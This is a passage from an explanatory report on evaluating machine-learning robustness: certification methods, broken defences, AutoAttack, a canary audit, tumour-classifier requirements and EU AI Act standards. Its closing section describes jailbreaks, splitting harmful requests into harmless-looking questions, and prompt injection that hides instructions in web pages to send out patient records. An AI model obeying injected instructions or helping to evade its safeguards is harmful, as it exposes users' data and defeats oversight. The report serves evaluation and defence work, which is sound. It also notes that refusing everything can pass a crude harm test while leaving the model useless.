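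### Certificates for larger networks

Certification methods for larger networks avoid the exhaustive search by leaving some cases undecided. One of them, interval bounds, calculates the range of values that each unit could take. If the inputs to a weighted sum can move by r₁, r₂ and so on, the sum can move by at most

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …,

and the calculation passes this range to the next layer. If the correct answer's lowest possible score exceeds every other answer's highest possible score, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

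Suppose a small network receives one input, x = 0.5, and answers "cat" if the score

max(0, 2x) − max(0, x) − 0.3

is positive. For positive x, this is just x − 0.3, so the answer stays "cat" until x has fallen by 0.2. With a permitted change of 0.1, interval bounds put the first term between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible score then appears to be 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the answer. It has combined the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, although no single x produces both. The method certifies changes of up to only 0.067, a third of the true limit.

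These errors build up over many layers, so developers usually train a network to have tight bounds, which can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with a method that combines interval bounds with a more precise linear calculation. At a limit of 8/255 per pixel, its clean accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 84.2% for the same architecture after ordinary adversarial training.

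Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the kind Prach and Lampert used in their experiments on training-set size, the outputs cannot move further than the input. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change the difference between two scores by at most √2 · ε. If the correct answer leads every other answer by more than that, the perturbation cannot change the prediction. At ε = 36/255, a common choice, the lead has to exceed 0.2. Checking this takes a single run of the network, but the network loses some flexibility because every layer has to satisfy the constraint.

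Randomized smoothing can certify a network without examining its internal structure. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. Then no perturbation with a total length below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

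can change the result of the vote.

The method works because moving the input a short distance shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. If the model labels a share p of the copies "cat", a perturbation of length r can lower that share no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.25, the share is guaranteed to stay above one half until r reaches 0.32 if p = 90%, or 0.58 if p = 99%.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator must estimate it. If the network gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which certifies a distance of 0.62. Certifying a distance of 0.95 would take about 100,000 copies, all with the same answer. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it applies to the vote, not to the original network. Prach and Lampert add that the method is slow because it usually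 needs several thousand runs for each input.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Certainty | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | The network itself | Proof | Can take too long on large networks |
| Interval bounds | The network itself | Proof | Misses many robust inputs unless training tightens the bounds |
| 1-Lipschitz network | The network itself | Proof | Constrains every layer |
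| Randomized smoothing | The majority vote over noisy copies | High probability | Thousands of runs per input |

Certified distances are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Jung and Szyller's smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier had an average certified distance of 0.455, measured as the total length of the perturbation. That number is much larger than a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, per pixel value, but a perturbation of that length spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each one by only about 2/255.

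### Defences that failed under better attacks

Few early defences came with certificates. Researchers instead attacked their own defences and reported high robust accuracy when the attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine made the usual attacks fail without making the network robust.

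Those attacks follow the slope of the model's loss, as the search in adversarial training does. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can push a value across a rounding boundary, so images that fool the model still exist.

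Athalye and colleagues got around this kind of defence by running the rounding step normally but leaving it out when calculating the slope. The rounded image is close to the original, so the slope is accurate enough to guide the attack. Other defences made random changes to each image, which gave the attacker a different slope every time, so the team averaged the slope over many random changes. A third kind of defence passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the slope became too small or too large to use, and the team rewrote the problem to avoid those calculations.

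Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy when tested without any added adversarial training, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, but Athalye and colleagues found that its underlying principle gave no protection. Adversarial training, which does not hide the slope, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

These failures had warning signs. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker with a full copy of the model should do at least as well as one without it. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit. If any of these expectations fails, or if random guessing finds errors that the attack missed, the attack is not working properly. Passing these checks is reassuring, but a better attack might still exist.

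Carlini and colleagues therefore urged developers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit the weaknesses of a specific defence and assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. Many developers took up the idea, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still describes successful attacks on thirteen defences published at leading conferences, all of which had come with attempts at adaptive testing. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences for language models also tend to look stronger than they are when they are tested only against fixed attacks.

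### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

Robustness was hard to measure partly because developers chose their own attacks and settings, so a weak test could make a defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, removes that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, a slope-following attack. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the slope, so hiding the slope does not stop it.

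Combining attacks can expose more failures even when the attacks are equally strong. Suppose two attacks each break 300 of 1,000 inputs but have only 150 of those in common. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 70%. Together they break 450 inputs, which lowers the figure to 55%.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the leaderboard used in Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary models, has AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022, it covered more than 120 defences (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). For each one, it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known figure, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack.

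The second figure matters because Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack gives every defence the same minimum test, which makes comparisons fairer and catches many weak defences. But its settings are public and fixed, so a developer can, even unintentionally, build a defence that resists its four attacks and little else.

Even the same attack can give different results depending on who programmed it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. The team gave every attack the same computing budget, recorded how far it lowered each network's accuracy at every perturbation size, and compared that with the best result any attack achieved at that size. An attack that always matched the best result would score 100%.

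On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the loss function. An evaluator who picked the second library would overestimate a model's robustness despite using what appears to be a strong, well-known attack. Other implementations crashed under certain conditions.

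AttackBench can show that one attack is worse than the others, but not that the best one finds every error, because it compares each attack only with the combined result of the attacks it tested. If all 102 attacks miss the same perturbation, an attack can score 100% and still overestimate robust accuracy.

### An audit with mislabelled images

A robust accuracy figure is also an average over inputs, so it does not show how easily an attack can change the model's answer on the most fragile ones. In an audit published in November 2026, Jung and Szyller created fragile inputs on purpose by mislabeling 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose images that an earlier model could barely classify and gave each the label of the most plausible wrong class. They then trained networks on the full training set, including these "canaries", with three versions of adversarial training.

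After ordinary adversarial training, the network gave the wrong label to 337 of the 500 canaries (67.4%). An attack with a limit of 8/255 changed 91.1% of those wrong answers back to the true label, while ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.8% of the test images that the network classified correctly.

| Training method | Success of ordinary attacks | Canaries given the wrong label | Of those, changed back to the true label |
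|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART (extra weight on difficult images) | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Jung and Szyller chose images near a boundary between classes and then trained the network to misclassify them. Each wrong answer probably occupied a small region surrounded by correct ones, like the clerk's mistakes in the homework example, so a small change to the image could easily restore the true label. That would be an improvement for a user, so the comparison between 36.8% and 91.1% does not mean that the network is more than twice as fragile as ordinary tests suggest.

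For the same reason, a low score in the last column is not clearly good. TRADES appears the most robust of the three, but it kept the wrong answer under attack on about 35% of all its canaries, compared with 6% for ordinary adversarial training. It had learned more of the wrong labels, and those predictions were harder to change.

Jung and Szyller also tried choosing the canaries and their wrong labels at random. With TRADES, the attack then restored the true label for 52.3% of the canaries the network had learned, while ordinary attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time. The gap was about half as wide as with the chosen canaries, so the selection probably accounts for much of the original difference. But the network had learned only 88 of the random canaries, so the 52.3% figure has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

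The audit shows that a network can be moderately vulnerable on average and still be very fragile at particular points. Of the canaries that the network had learned to misclassify under ordinary adversarial training, the attack restored the correct classification for 61% with changes of only 4/255, half the usual limit. To find out whether correctly labelled images can be equally fragile, an auditor could choose images by the same rule, keep their correct labels and attack them.

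### What a single counterexample can refute

Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences, randomized smoothing and the network trained for tight interval bounds. None of their attacks succeeded within a certified distance. The certificates also reflected the canaries' fragility. Under smoothing, the average certified distance was 0.061 for canaries, compared with 0.449 for regular images.

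A certificate rules out every permitted perturbation, so one successful attack would refute it. A robust accuracy of 70%, however, already allows for failures on 30% of inputs. If someone breaks one more of the 1,000 test inputs, the measured figure falls to 69.9%, but it remains true that the model was right on 70% of inputs under the original attack. A critic has to break many more inputs to show that the original figure was badly wrong.

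A counterexample to a certificate can have different causes, depending on the method. With interval bounds, it would mean that the proof or the software contains a mistake. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can cause this, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds. With randomized smoothing, a counterexample could also be one of the rare errors the method allows. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, we would expect at most ten wrong ones among 10,000.

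### Accuracy can be hard to measure too

One objection is that accuracy is not easy to measure either. Some test labels are wrong, test questions leak into training data, and the test cases may differ from the inputs the model receives in use. For open-ended tasks, experts may disagree about the correct answer. An evaluator could measure a model's robust accuracy on a good test set more precisely than its accuracy on a small or contaminated one.

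But these problems also affect robust accuracy, because it relies on the same inputs and labels. If 2% of the labels in the earlier test of 1,000 inputs are wrong, correcting them could move the measured accuracy and either bound on robust accuracy by up to two points each. The 25-point gap between the bounds would add to this uncertainty.

Given an input and its correct answer, an evaluator can run the model once to check whether it is right. Random errors in the accuracy estimate go in both directions and shrink as the test set grows. A weak attack, however, always makes robust accuracy look too high, by an unknown amount that a larger test set does not reduce.

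This difference disappears when there are few enough permitted perturbations to test them all. With 1,000 images and 100 permitted perturbations of each, an evaluator can measure robust accuracy on those images exactly by running the model 100,000 times. Sampling is also enough if the requirement concerns average performance under random noise. An evaluator has to search for the worst case only when the requirement covers every permitted perturbation and there are too many to test.

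## Why a robustness requirement is harder to state

Someone must decide which perturbations to permit before an evaluator can search for the worst one. On a laboratory benchmark, the definition may take one line, such as "up to 8/255 per pixel". For a product, someone has to list in advance what could disturb it in use, and that list is never complete.

### Two requirements for a tumour classifier

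Suppose a hospital group wants to buy a classifier that detects tumours in CT scans. The group's accuracy requirement might be that, among adult patients at its three hospitals, the classifier must detect at least 95% of tumours and wrongly flag at most 10% of tumour-free scans. A biopsy or a year of follow-up determines whether a tumour was present, and both limits must hold with 95% confidence.

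To write an accuracy requirement, the hospitals must choose the patients, the way to establish the correct answer, the measures, the limits and the confidence level. They might argue for weeks about how many false alarms to accept, but once they agree, an evaluator knows what to test.

A robustness requirement involves the same five choices, plus several more for each disturbance. Tamponi and colleagues list scanner model, patient size and radiation dose among the things that vary between CT scans. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also uses a tumour classifier as an example and adds unfamiliar kinds of tumour and deliberate tampering. The hospitals might settle on four disturbances.

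| Disturbance | Range | Average or worst case | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different scanner | Five named models | Worst scanner | Detection rate falls by at most 2 points | Real scans from each model |
| Lower radiation dose | Down to half the usual dose | Average over random noise | Detection rate falls by at most 3 points | Simulated noise |
| Unfamiliar tumour | Ten named rare types | Average over the types | Classifier refers at least 90% to a doctor | Archived cases |
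| Tampering | Up to 2/255 per pixel | Worst edit of each scan | Classifier still detects at least 80% of tumours | Attacks designed for this classifier |

Each row takes five choices, including the disturbance itself, so the robustness requirement takes 25. With k disturbances, it takes 5 + 5k. Someone else might divide the choices differently and get another total, but the total would still grow with each added disturbance.

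Setting a separate limit for each disturbance does not cover disturbances that occur together. Suppose the classifier's score for a tumour is 1.0 above the threshold, and a new scanner and a low dose each lower it by 0.6. The classifier still detects the tumour under either disturbance alone, but misses it when both occur. A requirement that also covers pairs of disturbances has to address six pairs if there are four disturbances, and 45 if there are ten.

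Testing the first row alone would take a lot of data. Measuring a detection rate of about 95% to within two points takes about 460 tumours. Measuring the difference in detection rate between two scanners that precisely takes about 910 from each, unless the same patients were scanned on both. Comparing five new scanners with the original would therefore take about 5,500 tumours.

The table also leaves out metal implants and patients who move during the scan. The hospitals could add these, but they would still miss something. As a fallback, they could require the classifier to recognise any unfamiliar scan and pass it to a doctor. But testing this requires examples of unfamiliar scans, so someone would have to write a list of those too.

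### Five measures of reliability

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study funded by CSET, measured five properties of models: detection of unfamiliar inputs, ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, and calibration. The team evaluated 234 existing models and trained 287 more. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images, or breast cancer in tissue samples.

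The five measures were largely independent of one another. Adversarial training, for example, usually made models much more robust to attack and slightly less accurate on ordinary images, but had no consistent effect on calibration or robustness to shift. Three training methods designed to improve robustness to shift did not improve it on the wildlife photographs, although they slightly improved calibration.

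CSET's summary reports that almost all the changes the team tried improved only one measure at a time. In their own paper, however, Corso and colleagues report that the best models trained with randomly altered images improved on all five measures. The largest gains were in calibration, where CSET reports no clear gain from such alterations. The two accounts may describe different models, since the paper concentrates on the best ones and many of the others had poorly chosen training settings.

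Pre-training helped more consistently. A model first trained on a large general collection of images was more robust to shift, better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pre-training raised its overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.1. It has since become standard, but the o3 model's mistakes on pictures with misleading cues show that it does not remove every weakness.

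The overall score is the average of the five measures. A model that scores 0.95 on four measures and zero on robustness to attack averages 0.76, the same as a model that scores 0.76 on all five. A hospital might prefer the first model and a content-moderation service the second. Corso and colleagues say the application should determine the weights, and they acknowledge that any average loses detail.

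Measuring robustness to shift with one number has a similar problem. Across the existing models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under a given shift better than accuracy under a different shift did.

The test of unfamiliar inputs also depended on a list, which contained random noise, pictures of cells and images from the other tasks. A tumour classifier that flags a photograph of a deer as unfamiliar might not flag a rare tumour. The results of four common detection methods also differed substantially, so the team averaged them.

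Corso and colleagues did not set acceptable levels for any of the measures, because these depend on how the system is used. Aviation rules can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while doctors accept much higher rates when the alternative treatment is also risky.

### Several kinds of perturbation

Even a requirement that covers only attacks on images needs more than one limit. The usual limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value, but only slightly. Another kind of limit applies to the total change, so an attacker can change a few values a lot.

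Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a total change of about 96. An attacker limited to a total change of 10 could not do that, but could change ten values from 0 to 1. Adversarial training against the first kind of change gives a network little exposure to the second.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these, the models did worse than random guessing, even when their average results had improved. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) made a similar comparison for ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their robust accuracy averaged about 64% under the leaderboard's own limit. It was 12.3 points lower on average across several types of perturbation, and 23.5 points lower, at about 40%, under the worst type for each model. The models were consistently weakest against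 perturbations with a limit on the total change.

The 23.5 points depend on how large a perturbation of each type is allowed to be, since a large enough perturbation of any type would defeat every model. The figure may also understate what an attacker could do by choosing the type separately for each image, because different types, like the attacks in AutoAttack, may fool the model on different images.

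A requirement that names only the leaderboard's limit therefore leaves out attacks that the same models handle much worse. Adding limits on other types of change would help, but whoever writes the requirement would then have to decide how much of one type is equivalent to a given amount of another. For a tumour classifier, they might ask whether a radiologist would overlook the change, and the answer could differ between a faint haze over the whole scan and ten bright dots.

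### When one kind of robustness harms another

Robustness to adversarial perturbations can also conflict with robustness to distribution shift. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcuts, which leaves it less robust to distribution shift. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined when this happens and found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect.

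One study examined a classifier with two features. Apart from noise, the core feature always points to the correct answer, while the shortcut feature does so in only a share of the training cases. The result depends on that share and on how clearly each feature separates the two classes.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a learner weights each feature by how far it leans towards the correct answer on average. If the shortcut has strength 2 and points the right way in 95% of cases, its average lean is 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. Attacking the training data shifts both features by 0.5 against the correct answer, so each average lean falls by 0.5 and the weaker feature loses a larger proportion of its weight.

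| Strength of core feature | Strength of shortcut | Cases where the shortcut is right | Shortcut's share of the weight, ordinary training | Shortcut's share, training on attacked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 64% | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 31% | 21% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 44% | 38% |

In the first row, the shortcut is clear and nearly always right, so training on attacked data makes the model rely on it more. In the second, the core feature is clearer and gains weight. In the third, the shortcut is clearer than the core feature but is wrong so often that its average lean is lower, so it loses weight.

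These rows follow the pattern that Wang, Pan and Wang found for attacks with a limit on each feature. Attacks with a limit on the overall length of the change did not bring the same benefit. Their experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data, and they note that it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. The hospitals could not easily predict whether training their classifier to resist tampering would make it better or worse on a new scanner, so they would have to test both.

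### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (reproduced in AESIA, 2025). Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness.

Paragraph 4 instead requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup systems as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, including with adversarial examples. Neither paragraph sets a limit or describes a test. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the European Commission is to encourage.

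Article 13, on transparency, partly fills the gap by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness for which the provider has tested the system. But it does not list the disturbances either, so a provider can largely choose which results to report.

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy either, and interprets it as whichever quality measures suit the task. A buyer can still compare two tumour classifiers' detection rates if they were measured on similar patients. Two robustness claims are harder to compare because they may cover entirely different disturbances.

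The Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Partly because of these delays, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in May 2026. This amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

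By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, and it covered quality management. The main standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in development. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these standards.

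The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is further along but covers only neural networks. Part 1, the 2021 report that defines robustness as holding under "any circumstances", summarizes test methods. Part 2 covers mathematical proofs. According to Talluri, a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, went to ballot in February 2026.

Until the European standard arrives, providers can follow the non-binding procedure in AESIA's guide. They set robustness goals and metrics, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, they return to whichever step needs correcting. After release, they should monitor the system and tell its users if it no longer meets the documented level of robustness. The system should also be able to alert a person or shut down safely when its robustness is in doubt.

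One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false complaints. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how the system responds. If one change turns "stole" into "bought", the correct answer may change too, so someone has to check the altered complaints. The example also doesn't specify how many changed answers would be too many, so although the guide makes the provider's choices explicit, it leaves the provider to make them.

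### General or domain-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot settle these choices, because the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, while adding standards for particular domains. For each domain, experts would list the likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. A regularly updated repository would contain recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones.

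The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific systems. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible to do both. They add that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards bodies, allows domain-specific specifications and asks for at least a range of technical options.

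General standards are easier to write and maintain than separate standards for each domain, and they cover systems that fit no established domain. The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the general standards, and writing separate standards for medicine, hiring and policing would add to their work. A general standard could also require every provider to document its disturbances, limits and evidence, which would at least let a buyer see what the provider had left out.

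The main weakness of letting providers choose the disturbances for a robustness test is that they have an incentive to pick ones their systems already withstand. If the maker of a tumour classifier knows that it fails on images from one scanner, it can leave that scanner out of the test. A standard for medical imaging could name the scanners that every provider must test.

Developers can build systems that pass a fixed list of tests and little else, as they can with a fixed set of attacks. The repository would help because its tests would change over time. But providers' contributions to it would only be informative, and the presumption of conformity comes from the standards. A provider could therefore meet an old standard while ignoring a newer, harder test in the repository.

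CSET also advises against a single technical specification or test for reliability, and recommends choosing the properties that matter for each use. For the tumour classifier, a general standard could require all 25 choices to be written down, and a medical standard could set the ones that should not be left to the seller, such as the scanners and the lowest acceptable detection rate.

### Language models without a fixed task

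Domain-specific standards are written for systems used in one domain, but a general-purpose language model may answer medical questions, write programs and draft contracts. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this generality makes problems of attack and defence harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An image classifier has one task, and an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong answer. For language models, researchers often study jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise may be unable to tell whether instructions for making a bomb would work. Evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, but some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A model that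 refuses everything would pass such a test but be useless, so the requirement also has to define usefulness.

There is also no natural limit on which prompts the requirement should cover. An altered image can be compared with its original, and if the change is small enough, the correct answer usually stays the same. A jailbreak need not resemble any ordinary prompt, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Testing every input is impossible in both cases, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and even one small image has far too many permitted versions to test. The requirement also needs to exclude some prompts, such as those that only get the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied, because the repetition is not evidence of a meaningful new weakness.

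A requirement can be more precise when it concerns an action. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The hospitals could require that an email assistant never follow such instructions to send patient records to an outside address. An evaluator can check whether the assistant sent the records, but can't test it on every possible web page.

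Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that the problems look harder because researchers are finally working on real security problems, after years of studying small pixel changes that were always a simplification. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness is useful even when nobody can define harm exactly, but they think scientific progress needs narrower problems with clear measures of success.

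Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because some outputs, such as instructions for building a bomb, are unacceptable in every context, while the label "cat" is right for some pictures and wrong for others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. A requirement would then have to cover whole series of conversations, possibly from different accounts.

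Some researchers think filters and other safeguards around a model are enough if they make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that these safeguards protect users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test defences that are complicated and secret. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the progress is mostly on average cases and that most models still produce harmful content under a determined attack.

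The benefit of reducing the average success rate of attacks depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a safeguard cuts the success rate from 10% to 0.1% per independent attempt, an attacker needs about 700 attempts instead of seven for an even chance of success. That could stop a casual user but not someone with an automated program. A requirement could therefore specify how many attempts a system must withstand, but it would also have to specify the attacker, the tools available, and what counts as success.
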